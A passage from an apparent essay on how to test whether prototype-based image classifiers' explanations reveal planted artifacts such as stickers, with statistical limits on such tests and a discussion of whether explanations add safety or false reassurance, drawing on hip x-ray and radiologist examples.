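The developer also has to decide in advance what counts as an explanation showing the sticker, and measure false alarms on a network trained without it. If people will read the explanations, the test should include people who don't know about the sticker, because a heatmap can mark it without anyone noticing.

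The result applies only to that artifact, that network and images of that kind. Retraining the network could spread the sticker over different prototypes. To certify the training procedure, the developer would need to repeat the test on several trained networks. Even five successes out of five would only show that fewer than 45% of training runs fail.

Generalising to other artifacts is harder still, because nobody has a list of all the artifacts that occur in real data, and those that people think of planting are probably unlike those they overlook. Even if a developer could draw 20 at random from such a list, and the explanation revealed every one, the upper limit on the share of artifacts it fails to reveal would be 14%. To cover known weaknesses, a developer can still plant artifacts such as a small sticker, a change to the whole image and a feature that overlaps the object.

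Planting an artifact requires training a separate network, because nobody would release a network with a deliberate shortcut. The test therefore certifies only the separate network's explanations, and the developer has to argue that the released network's explanations behave the same way.

### One layer of assurance, or false reassurance

Self-explaining networks could be useful in a safety argument even if their explanations sometimes fail, because they would be one safeguard among several. Suppose tests on new data catch 80% of shortcuts and a review of the explanations catches 50%. If the two safeguards fail independently, only 10% of shortcuts get past both. The review can also suggest new tests. For example, a developer would have no reason to test hip x-rays with and without a particular view until someone suspected that the view mattered.

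The opposing argument is that a misleading explanation is worse than none because it makes people less careful. If a team drops the tests on new data because the explanations look sensible, 50% of shortcuts go undetected in this example, compared with 20% with the tests alone. Even when the team keeps the tests, reviewing explanations adds little if it mostly catches the same conspicuous artifacts as the tests. Kim and colleagues' participants often found explanations for wrong predictions convincing, and someone who controls the training can keep a backdoor trigger out of the explanations.

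In Adebayo and colleagues' user study, people who saw explanations were no more willing to recommend a faulty network than people who saw only its predictions. This is some evidence that explanations don't make people trust a faulty network more. However, the study used post-hoc explanations, and a prototype network's matching pictures may be more persuasive.

Before release, developers can avoid most of the harm by treating an artifact in an explanation as a reason to run an experiment, and by requiring the same tests as for a network without explanations when no artifact appears, since they learn little from its absence.

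A radiologist can't follow this rule as easily, because an explanation comes with every prediction and there is no time to run experiments. Predictions alone can help. Nauta and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists detected hip fractures better when they also saw a neural network's prediction. A trial could measure whether explanations add to this benefit or reduce it. It would give radiologists x-rays, including some that the network had misclassified because of an artifact, and compare how often they overruled those errors with and without the explanation.
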